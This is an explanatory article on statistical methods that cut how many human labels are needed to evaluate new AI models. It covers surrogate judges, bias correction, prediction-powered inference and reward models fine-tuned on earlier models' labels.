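# Evaluating New AI Models with Fewer Human Labels by Reusing What Was Learned from Earlier Ones

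## What must be labelled again when a new model arrives

Model evaluation measures how well an AI system performs a task. An evaluator gives the model inputs, such as questions, documents or user requests, and scores its outputs. Sometimes a program can do the scoring, for instance by comparing multiple-choice answers with a key. Otherwise, people have to read and judge the outputs, and they must repeat much of that work for each new model. Researchers in machine learning, information retrieval and machine translation have developed ways to reduce this work by reusing findings from earlier evaluations.

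The target model is the new model whose quality the evaluator wants to estimate. Source models are earlier models that already have human labels or scores. A human label is a person's verdict that the evaluator treats as ground truth. The pool is the set of unlabelled inputs or outputs from which the evaluator chooses which to label. Fresh labels are those that people produce for the target model during its evaluation.

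A surrogate is an inexpensive predictor of the human label, or of the target model's loss (a number for how wrong an output is). *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used the word for a second model that predicts the right answers to test questions before anyone has labelled them. Many surrogates are judges, which take an output and predict the verdict a person would give on it. A transferred surrogate is one built from the labels or scores of source models, or from earlier tasks.

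### Labels on inputs and labels on outputs

Some human labels describe an input, so they remain valid when a new model arrives. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. As long as a program can compare a model's answers with these annotations, new models need no further human labels.

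Other labels describe one model's output, so a new model's outputs don't have them yet. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, contains labels of both kinds. Forty-seven business experts wrote 413 open-ended questions from cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements for a good answer. Six leading models answered every question. Two experts then graded each response on a five-part rubric, marked every checklist item as hit, partial or miss, and ranked the six responses. The questions and checklists are labels on inputs and could be reused unchanged for a seventh model, but its responses would need new grades, checklist marks and rankings.

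Marking the responses took a lot of expert time. They averaged about 7,500 words, an expert needed around five hours to grade all six responses to one question, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours. At that rate, one more model would need nearly 700 hours of expert time, plus time to reread some of the older responses for the preference ranking. Arnal and colleagues write that adding newer models becomes "incrementally infeasible" without replicating the full study, because the organisation loses access to the experts who took part. They also expect that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. A seventh model's score from new experts could therefore differ from the old scores for reasons unrelated to the model.

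New models arrive faster than studies of this size can keep up with. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 successive leaders on its index of language-model capability from February 2024 through June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks. Some of these changes of leader fall within the index's margin of error, so a stricter count would give a longer median time.

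Small projects also need new labels when they add models. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a study of AI agents that explain the inner parts of neural networks, the researchers first annotated outputs from two models, with 110 instances at the level of single components. When they added two more models, they needed a second round of annotation on a reduced set of 17 components, which came to 68 instances across four models.

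In search, a relevance judgment applies to a specific query and document, so it can be reused whenever a new system returns a document already judged for that query. Researchers call the unjudged documents "holes" and usually count them as irrelevant, which puts the new system at a disadvantage. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, estimated the size of the holes by removing one research team's systems at a time and counting the documents that only those systems had found. The average was about 18.6 documents in one collection and 7.6 in another. Labels can rarely be reused for a language model that writes long answers, since it almost never repeats an earlier answer word for word. A model that replies with a name or a "yes" may well repeat an earlier answer, and then the old label still applies.

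### Saving labels and saving computation

A large literature on "efficient benchmarking" tries to reduce computation rather than human labelling. According to *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), running one language model through HELM, a broad collection of tests, could take over 4,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). Most efficient benchmarking methods have the new model answer fewer questions, and those questions already have answer keys.

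*Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to evaluate a new model with less computation by reusing earlier models' results. The method records which test images each earlier model classified correctly and uses these records to sort the images from easy to hard. The new model then classifies a small sample spread along that order. From this sample, the method finds the level of difficulty beyond which the model mostly fails, and uses it to predict the model's results on the remaining images. In experiments with about 31,000 models, this reduced the computation from 180 GPU days to 5 GPU hours. It saved no human labels, because every image was already labelled.

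Findings of this kind apply to human labelling when each entry in the table is a person's judgement of an output, because each item skipped is then one fewer judgement to collect. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) studied this setting in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, using data from the annual WMT machine-translation evaluations, where people score the translations. They used automatic measures to find the source texts on which the competing systems differed most, and selected those for human evaluation. The resulting ranking of systems matched what random selection gave, with 70% as many human annotations.

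Label saving is the share of new labels that a method avoids while keeping the estimate equally accurate. Here it is 30%, but the accuracy is that of a ranking. Texts chosen because systems disagree on them are not typical, so the average score on them may differ from the average over the whole test set.

Results from one literature also transfer less well to the other because their records differ in size. A table of automatic scores can cover thousands of models, while EuroExec covers six, so a method that needs many models to learn which items are hard has little data to learn from there. Human verdicts are also noisier than automatic scores, since two people often disagree about the same output.

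### The baseline cost

Any saving needs a baseline, and the usual one is random labelling. The evaluator draws n outputs at random from the pool, people label them, and the share that pass is the estimate. If the true pass rate is p, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth through the luck of the draw) is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

About 95% of the time the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. To keep that margin below h, the evaluator needs

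n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where a margin of 3 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 labels. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, applies the same formula to 2,000 items checked by people and gets a margin of 2.2 points. Halving the margin from 3 points to 1.5 quadruples the number of labels to about 4,270.

Fewer labels suffice when the rate is far from one half. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated the numbers for 95% intervals with the Agresti-Coull method, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and so behaves better near 0 and 1:

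| True rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 |

These label counts are for estimating one rate. An evaluator who wants a separate rate for each subject area needs that many labels in each. EuroExec has 74 finance questions, so an estimated rate near one half for finance alone has a margin of error of about 11 points.

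More labels are needed when they come in groups, such as several answers about one document or several messages from one user. Labels in the same group tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent labels. Anglin gives the standard correction, which multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the group size and ρ measures the resemblance within groups. With ρ at 0.1 and groups of 30, the factor is 3.9, so 1,070 labels carry about as much information as 275 independent ones.

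The 1.96 rule also relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 labels. If a model passes every item in a small test, the formula gives a margin of zero. For fewer than a few hundred labels, they recommend Wilson intervals, which correct for this, or simple Bayesian intervals.

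The cost of 1,070 labels depends on who gives them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports a cost of $416 for crowd workers' labels on 5,000 comments, or about 8 cents each. At that rate, the baseline would cost roughly $90. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of expert labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour. If each verdict took an hour at the top rate, the same baseline would cost more than $500,000 for every new model.

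### Bias, variance and correlation

The error in an estimate comes from bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the true value and the average the estimate would have over many repetitions of the sampling. Variance is the spread of the estimate around that average, and its square root is the standard error. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Random labelling gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one with zero bias, as Kossen and colleagues note, but the variance can be high when the labelled sample is much smaller than the pool.

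Judging more outputs reduces the variance of an estimate but not its bias. Suppose a judge's pass rate is 5 percentage points too high and an evaluator uses it without correction. With 100,000 judged outputs, the margin of sampling error is only about 0.3 points, which makes the estimate look reliable even though it is still 5 points too high.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in the human labels. A surrogate can be highly correlated with human labels and still be biased. For example, a judge that scores every answer half a point above the human score correlates perfectly with the human scores.

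In EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues gave the experts' grading task to a language model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a correlation for rank orders. The judge's rankings correlated with those of individual experts at 0.47 to 0.51, while the experts correlated with each other at only 0.34 to 0.43. Yet the judge gave the best model, Fable 5, a mean rubric score of 4.54, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04. The judge's bias was positive for one model and negative for the other, so adding a single constant to all its scores could not remove it.

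Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's higher correlation to its more widely spread scores. But stretching a scale does not by itself change a rank correlation, and noise in the individual experts' rankings could also explain the pattern. They tested only one judge, but its scores would have ranked the six models correctly while overstating the gap between first and last as 1.82 points instead of 1.10.

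Such a bias need not affect the final estimate if the evaluator corrects the judge's scores using new human labels on a random sample of items, although a poor judge then saves little labelling. An evaluator who collects no new labels cannot detect the error.

Correlation also affects comparisons between models. If two models each score near one half on 1,070 independent labels, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points, wider than the 3-point margin on either score. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, a gap of 2 points on a few thousand items is often within the noise. Giving both models the same inputs narrows the margin, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the two sets of results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 3 points.

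Old verdicts on a source model's outputs are still somewhat useful if the target model answers the same questions and the evaluators apply the same standard. In repeated resampling of EuroExec, about 100 questions were typically enough for a paired test to distinguish each model from the next in the ranking at the 1% significance level. Distinguishing models closer in quality would take more questions.

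### What evaluators can carry over

Evaluators can reuse a judge, a record of scores, or a learned way of evaluating from earlier models. A judge is built from outputs and people's verdicts on them. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, on part of the existing relevance judgments so that it could judge the documents a new search system returns that nobody has labelled. It agreed with the human assessors far better than GPT-3.5 did when prompted with instructions and one or two examples.

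A record of scores, such as the table that Prabhu and colleagues kept, shows which items were hard and which separated strong models from weak ones. This helps identify where a few new labels would be most informative, but the record contains no judgments of the target model's outputs. Both a judge and a record can mislead if the target model succeeds or fails in ways the source models did not.

Many past evaluations can be used to learn how to run new ones, for instance which items to send to people. Zouhar and colleagues trained a predictor that uses only the source text to estimate how useful a human evaluation of its translations would be. Organisers can use it before any system has translated anything, or before they know which systems will take part. The method works only on new texts that resemble those in its training data.

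## Combining a surrogate with fresh human labels

Suppose a target model has produced 10,000 outputs, a judge has marked each one as a pass or a fail, and the evaluator wants to know what share of them people would pass. The evaluator can average the judge's verdicts, adjust that average with error rates measured on source models, or correct it with fresh human labels on a random sample of the outputs. Only the third method keeps the estimate unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

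### Averaging the judge's verdicts

A judge can fail good outputs and pass bad ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it passes. If the true pass rate is p, the judge's own pass rate q is on average

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

With a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.10 and a true pass rate of 0.80, the judge passes 74% of the outputs, 6 points below the true rate. The judge's pass rate is right only if it makes no mistakes or wrongly passes as many outputs as it wrongly fails.

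Averaging also shrinks the differences between models. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the gap between their judged pass rates is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If J is 0.8, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4 points.

### Correcting with error rates from source models

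An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true pass rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges and estimates their error rates from human-labelled outputs. If those outputs come from source models, the evaluator needs no fresh labels.

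Suppose the judge had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on the source models, and passes 74% of the target model's outputs. The corrected estimate of the target's pass rate is (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 0.80. But if the target model's wrong answers are more convincing than the source models' were, the judge may pass 30% of them instead of 10%. The true pass rate would then be (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.73. The corrected estimate would be almost 7 points too high, while the uncorrected 0.74 would be off by less than 1 point.

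The judge's verdicts do not reveal the mistake, because a 74% pass rate fits both situations equally well. If the old error rates are treated as exact, 10,000 outputs give a 95% interval of about 79% to 81%, which is far from the true rate.

Some algebra shows how large the error can get. If only the FPR is wrong,

error = (true FPR − assumed FPR) × (1 − p) / J,

where J comes from the assumed rates. In the example this is 0.20 × 0.267 / 0.80, or 0.067. For a mistake in the TPR, p takes the place of 1 − p. Dividing by J means that a weak judge magnifies any mistake. The formula also shows which rate matters more. If a model passes 95% of the time, a mistake in the TPR does 19 times as much damage as an equal mistake in the FPR. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, find the same pattern for a related estimator: when failures are rare,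 the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good outputs matters most.

The correction carries over to a new model if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is good, and not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, checked this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key. He had two judges mark the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and calculated J separately for each model:

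| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the two models were small enough to be chance in mathematics but not in biology, where Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3's answers were hardly better than guesses. Fiedler also reports a case in which using one set of error rates for both models made the estimated difference clearly negative, although the true difference was positive. In his simulations, the true gap was 5 points and the judge had a J of 0.3 on one model. When J was 0.6 on the other model, the shared correction had more bias than the raw averages.

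Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model before sharing error rates between them. He says that finding no clear difference in J is necessary but not sufficient to justify sharing. The check also requires labels on the target model's outputs, which offsets some of the labels saved by reusing the old error rates.

### Correcting with fresh random labels

For the third estimate, people label m outputs drawn at random from the pool of N. Let Y be the human label of an output and F the judge's score for it. The estimate is

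(mean of Y over the m labelled outputs) + λ × (mean of F over all N outputs − mean of F over the m labelled outputs),

where λ is a number that sets how much weight the judge gets.

Several fields arrived at this formula separately. In simulation research, F is called a "control variate". Since 2023, machine learning researchers have called the version with λ = 1 prediction-powered inference (PPI) and the version that tunes λ to the data PPI++. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already had an equivalent of each, the difference estimator for PPI and the generalised regression estimator for PPI++.

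Suppose people pass 74.5% of 1,000 labelled outputs. The judge passes 75.5% of the same outputs but 74% of the whole pool, which suggests that the sample is slightly easier. With λ = 1, the estimate falls by 1.5 points to 73%. With λ = 0.61, the best value for this judge, it falls to 73.6%.

The estimate stays unbiased because the labelled outputs are a random draw from the pool. On average, the judge's mean over them equals its mean over the pool, so the difference in brackets averages zero, and so does λ times that difference. This leaves the mean of the human labels, which is unbiased by itself. The result holds for any F, even a judge that scores at random.

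This approach relies on choosing the outputs to label at random. An evaluator who deliberately labels some kinds of output more often has to reweight the labels. Problems also arise if raters skip the outputs they find hardest to judge. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show that when the chance of getting a label depends on the label itself, every method they tested is biased, including the plain average of the labels.

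To find the best λ, rewrite the estimate as

λ × (mean of F over the pool) + (mean of Y − λF over the labelled outputs).

When the pool is much larger than the labelled sample, nearly all the noise comes from the second part. Its variance is the variance of Y − λF divided by m. If s² is the variance of the human labels, the variance of Y − λF is

s² − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F).

The variance of Y − λF is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F), where it equals s²(1 − ρ²). Here s² is the variance of Y, and ρ is the correlation between Y and F. Subtracting λF removes the variation in the human labels that the judge can predict, so only the remaining variation adds sampling error when we label a limited number of examples.

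At this value of λ, Y − λF is uncorrelated with F, so the variances of the two parts simply add up. The first part contributes λ² Var(F) / N, which equals s²ρ² / N. The total is

variance = s² [ (1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N ].

A constant bias in the judge does no harm here, because it leaves ρ unchanged. Plain PPI fixes λ at 1, so it can be less precise than using the labels alone. When labels are a small share of the pool, the variance formula in Song and colleagues implies that plain PPI is more precise only if the best λ is above one half.

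### How many labels a judge saves

Take s² = 0.25, which is the variance of pass-or-fail labels when half the outputs pass, with ρ = 0.5 and a pool of 10,000. Labels alone give a variance of 0.25/1,000 with 1,000 labels. To match that with the judge's help, the evaluator needs

0.75/m + 0.25/10,000 = 1/1,000,

which gives m ≈ 769. The label saving is 23%. With an unlimited pool it would be ρ², or 25%.

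Savings grow slowly at first as the correlation rises, because they depend on its square. The table shows how many human labels, combined with the surrogate, give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone, for a pool of 10,000 outputs. The last column shows how often a pass-or-fail judge must agree with people to reach each correlation, assuming half the outputs are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones.

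| Correlation ρ | Labels needed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 918 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 769 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 536 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 385 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 207 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 107 | 97.5% |

Reducing the number of human labels tenfold thus requires a correlation of about 0.95, or a judge that disagrees with the human label on only one output in 40. People often disagree with each other more than that. A judge no more accurate than the target model can at best halve the number of labels.

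Measured savings on human preferences are far smaller. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used the method to estimate win rates, or how often people prefer one model's response to another's. When the judge was a reward model, which gives each response a score, they converted the two scores r₁ and r₂ into a predicted preference for the first response, 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Without fine-tuning, judges saved at most 12.2% of the labels, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Fine-tuning them on earlier models' labels roughly doubled that saving.

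According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), no asymptotically unbiased method can beat the factor 1 − ρ² when the human label and the judge's verdict are both pass or fail. With graded scores, a curve fitted to the relation between the judge's scores and the human ones can do better than a single λ. Apart from that, saving more labels requires a better surrogate.

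### One judge under each estimate

The table compares all these methods on the judge whose FPR rose from 0.10 to 0.30. It assumes the true pass rate of 73.3%, a pool of 10,000 outputs, and 1,000 fresh labels for the methods that use them. The standard errors follow from variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Estimate | Average result | Standard error |
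|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 74.0% | 0.4 points |
| Corrected with source models' error rates | 80.0% | 0.5 points |
| Fresh labels alone | 73.3% | 1.4 points |
| Corrected with error rates from fresh labels | 73.3% | 2.0 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 73.3% | 1.3 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.61) | 73.3% | 1.1 points |

The old error rates give a precise but wrong estimate, while PPI++ gives one that is right on average. The judge's ρ² is 0.37, so it would still save 37% of the labels in a very large pool. The saving would have been 53% if the FPR had stayed at 0.10 and the true pass rate had been 80%. The judge's decline therefore reduces the saving in labels but does not bias the PPI++ estimate.

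Using the fresh labels to re-estimate the judge's error rates also removes the bias, but here it is worse than ignoring the judge. This correction uses the labels only to estimate the error rates, so it discards their direct evidence about the pass rate. It then increases the noise by dividing it by J, which is 0.6. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples even plain PPI always has a smaller variance than this correction.

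### Planning the number of labels

The evaluator has to choose m before the labelling starts. Chen, Guo and Li provide a formula for studies that test whether a rate differs from some reference value. Let Δ be the smallest difference worth detecting. For a test at the 5% level that should detect Δ with 80% probability, define S = Δ / (1.96 + 0.84). If the judge scores U further outputs that people do not label, the number of labels needed is

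m = [ s² − S²U + √( (s² − S²U)² + 4S²U s²(1 − ρ²) ) ] / (2S²).

The formula comes from setting the variance of the estimate equal to S² and solving for m. Detecting a difference of 5 points with s² = 0.25 would take 785 human labels if no judge were used. With 10,000 judged outputs and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 600 labels. The rule of thumb, which multiplies 785 by 1 − ρ², gives 589.

Published descriptions of judges often report error rates rather than correlations. Chen, Guo and Li convert error rates into correlations with Cov(Y, F) = TPR × p − p × q and Var(F) = q(1 − q). This requires error rates that hold for the target model and a guess at the true pass rate p. A wrong guess is much less serious here than in the error-rate correction, because it leads to a study of the wrong size instead of a biased estimate.

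A small pilot can replace the guess, but its estimate will be imprecise. With 50 labels and an observed correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, so the saving could be from 7% to 47%.

When the evaluator compares two models on the same inputs, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the models' human labels and the difference in their judge scores. Chen, Guo and Li note that this correlation can be well above or below the judge's correlation with human labels on either model alone. For instance, a judge's scores may reflect which questions are hard but not which of two answers is better.

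### When there are only a few labels

The variance formula assumes that the evaluator knows the best λ. In practice λ comes from the labels, and with few labels the error in λ can outweigh the help from the judge. Mani and colleagues calculated where the balance lies. If human labels and judge scores follow a normal distribution and the pool is very large, PPI++ beats the plain average of m labels only if

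|ρ| > 1/√(m − 2).

The correlation must exceed 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. Some evaluators use cross-fitting, which means estimating λ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This raises the threshold to 1/√(m/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels. A judge like the off-the-shelf ones in Zhou and colleagues' study would bring roughly no net benefit in that case.

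The losses below the threshold are modest. With a useless judge and 20 labels, cross-fitting raises the variance by 11%. More often, the variance falls, but by less than the formula predicts. At ρ = 0.5, the predicted reduction is 25%, but with 20 labels and cross-fitting it is only 11%.

Cross-fitting can need more labels to help on real data than on normally distributed data. Mani and colleagues tested the method on protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. By the formula, cross-fitting should have started to help at about 8 labels, but it took about 20.

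Estimating λ from the same labels that go into the estimate, without splitting them, also introduces a small bias outside the normal case, though Zhou and colleagues treat it as negligible. A more serious problem is that the confidence interval can be too narrow. Mani and colleagues show that the usual interval is always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the actual error is larger. In the AlphaFold data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels. Cross-fitting largely avoided this.

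### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

Shen and colleagues propose a compromise for small samples. Their method finds the pass rate, TPR and FPR that make the observed human labels and judge verdicts most probable, but restricts TPR and FPR to set ranges. This rules out implausible estimates of TPR and FPR that a few unlucky labels might otherwise produce.

Shen and colleagues compute a range for each error rate from the fresh labels. Given those labels and no prior knowledge, the error rate has a 75% probability of falling within its range. The ranges narrow as more labels are added.

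In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, the method reduced the expected squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates within each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

The method reduces variance but is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Shen and colleagues analyse what happens when the error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias does not shrink as data accumulate, but the reduction in variance does, so with enough labels the unconstrained estimate is more accurate.

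Taking the ranges from source models, where labels are plentiful, would bring back the danger in the FPR example. Shen and colleagues leave this transfer to future work. A range of 0.05 to 0.15 based on old models would exclude the target model's true rate of 0.30. Enough fresh labels could at least expose the conflict by showing an error rate far outside the range.

### Using several surrogates

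An evaluator can give each of several judges its own λ. The saving then depends on R², the share of the variation in human labels that all the judges together can predict. A second judge helps only as far as it predicts something the first one misses. Suppose two judges each have a correlation of 0.5 with the human labels. R² is 0.50 if their scores are uncorrelated, twice the value for either judge alone, but only 0.28 if their scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Language model judges often make similar mistakes, so the second case may be more realistic.

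*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the price of each judge. Its method, MultiPPI, uses the labelled outputs to estimate how strongly the judges correlate with people and with one another. It then calculates how many outputs each judge or combination of judges should score within a budget. For example, an expensive judge might score a small part of the pool while a cheap one scores far more.

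They tested MultiPPI with 250 labelled examples in each of three settings. One was estimating the win rate between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best single judge at low budgets, and a combination of Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best standard method at high ones. Pro alone was never the best choice, because it correlated no better with users' preferences than Flash did. MultiPPI had a lower error than all of these at every budget.

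In another test, judges looked for errors in mathematical proofs. Longer reasoning improved a judge's correlation with the right answers but did not remove its bias, so an uncorrected average from even the longest-reasoning judge would still have been wrong. With PPI++, the cheaper judges that reasoned briefly gave lower errors at small budgets, and those that reasoned longer did better only at larger budgets.

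Combining signals has worked even better where answers are clearly right or wrong. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used judge scores, comparisons with other models, the model's stated confidence and disagreement between judges to estimate accuracy separately for each subject or difficulty level. They report relative efficiencies between 2.73 and 11.03 across eight benchmarks. These benchmarks have answer keys, so the figures are weak evidence about preferences or writing quality.

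Their gain formula, which follows from the variance formula above, is 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²), where π is the labelled share of the pool. The gain falls as π rises, so the surrogate helps less in a small pool, where a given number of labels is a larger share. For a new model's answers to EuroExec's 413 questions, with 100 of them labelled and an assumed R² of 0.25, the gain is 1.23. The 100 labels would then give the same precision as 123 labels without the surrogate, saving the experts about 19 hours at about 50 minutes per response.

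Each additional surrogate adds a coefficient to estimate from the same labels. Both research groups therefore use methods that pull uncertain estimates towards safer values. Even so, when Cowen-Breen and colleagues cut the number of labelled examples to 10, the intervals from every method contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

### Keeping training labels separate

If an evaluator uses the same fresh labels to train the judge on the target model's outputs and then to correct it, the correction can miss the judge's bias. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the judge memorises all 1,000 labels during training. Its scores on those outputs then match the human labels exactly, so the measured error is zero and the best λ appears to be 1. The human and judge means over the labelled outputs cancel, leaving the judge's average over the pool as the estimate. This estimate contains all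 the judge's bias on the other 9,000 outputs, yet its calculated margin of error is less than 1 point.

A judge tends to do better on its training examples than on new ones, even if it hasn't memorised them all. If the same labels are used to train the judge and to correct its errors, the correction is too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and demonstrated it with satellite-based predictions of house prices, where intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Choosing the judge's prompt by how well its verdicts match the fresh labels is a milder form of the same mistake.

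The simplest remedy is to train the judge on some of the labels and use the rest for the correction, but this leaves fewer labels for each purpose. Cross-fitting uses every label for both purposes without testing any judge on an output it was trained on. The evaluator divides the labels into, say, five parts, trains a judge on four of them, measures its errors on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for the correction.

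A judge trained only on source models' labels does not require splitting the fresh labels between training and correction. All of them can go into the correction, as long as the evaluator finalizes the judge before drawing the random sample. This is an advantage of transferred surrogates when there are only a few dozen fresh labels, too few to both train a judge and check it.

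## Training the surrogate on labels from earlier models

A transferred surrogate is more useful the more closely its predictions correlate with human judgments of a model it wasn't trained on. Zhou and colleagues measured how much training on source models' labels raises that correlation and so reduces the number of human labels needed.

### How the training works

To fine-tune a reward model, the evaluator gathers comparisons in which people chose between two source models' responses to the same prompt. The reward model scores each response, and the two scores give a predicted probability that people prefer the first. For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a probability of 0.69. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to raise this probability if people preferred the first response and to lower it if they preferred the second.

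Zhou and colleagues dropped ties from the training data and trained on the remaining comparisons only once. They started from openly available reward models that could already predict preferences to some extent, so training on the old labels only had to adapt them to the new setting.

The finished reward model takes only text as input, so it can score a new model's responses without any change. Some of what it learned should still apply to those responses, such as how much these users care about brevity or correct code. Other patterns may hold only among the source models. For example, if the weaker source models tended to open with an apology, the reward model may score apologies lower even when a better model has good reason to apologize.

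### Leaving out one model at a time

To imitate the arrival of a new model, Zhou and colleagues left out each of K models in turn and trained a reward model on the comparisons among the rest. They then tested that reward model on the comparisons between the omitted model and the others. For every pair of models, they squared the correlation between the predicted and human preferences, then averaged the results.

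They did this with two sets of human preferences. The Chatbot Arena set has about 33,000 preferences on 20 models. The models form 190 pairs, 121 of which had the 100 or more labels needed to be usable. MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions for chatbots, has about 3,360 preferences on 6 models, with 14 usable pairs out of 15. The table gives the mean label saving. The numbers in the reward models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

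| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B, as released | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B, as released | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, as released | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned | 12.2% | 11.9% |

Fine-tuning increased the saving in human labels by at least 5 percentage points in every case. The biggest gain was for Skywork-8B on Chatbot Arena, where the saving roughly tripled, corresponding to a rise in correlation from about 0.29 to 0.50. Before fine-tuning, Skywork-8B had saved fewer labels on Chatbot Arena than the much smaller GRM-2B, so a reward model's performance as released is a poor guide to how well it will do after training.

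The gains were smaller on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena, perhaps because there was less to train on. Omitting one of MT-Bench's six models leaves 10 of the 15 pairs, or roughly 2,200 preferences, while omitting one of Chatbot Arena's twenty leaves 171 of the 190 pairs, or about 30,000. But GRM-2B gained about as much on MT-Bench as on Chatbot Arena, so the extra labels may mainly help the larger model, Skywork-8B. On MT-Bench, the fine-tuned Skywork-8B beat GPT-4 by only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

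These savings were calculated from correlations, so Zhou and colleagues checked them by resampling. For each number of labels, they drew 1,000 random samples, estimated the win rate with and without the judge, and compared the errors. The actual savings closely matched the calculated ones. They also tried the fine-tuned Skywork-8B without any fresh labels, and its average was still well off the true win rate, because training on old labels had raised the correlation without removing the bias.

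Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on the price of a label and the number of models still to be evaluated. On Chatbot Arena, the fine-tuned Skywork-8B raised label savings 12.6 percentage points above those of the best judges without fine-tuning, or about 135 labels per comparison from a baseline of 1,070. At the crowd workers' rate of 8 cents a label, that saves about $11, which may not cover the training run on four high-end GPUs. At $500 a label, it would save about $67,000, if the gain were the same for expert judgments. The evaluator pays for the training once and can reuse the reward model for later target models, as long as its correlation with human labels holds up.

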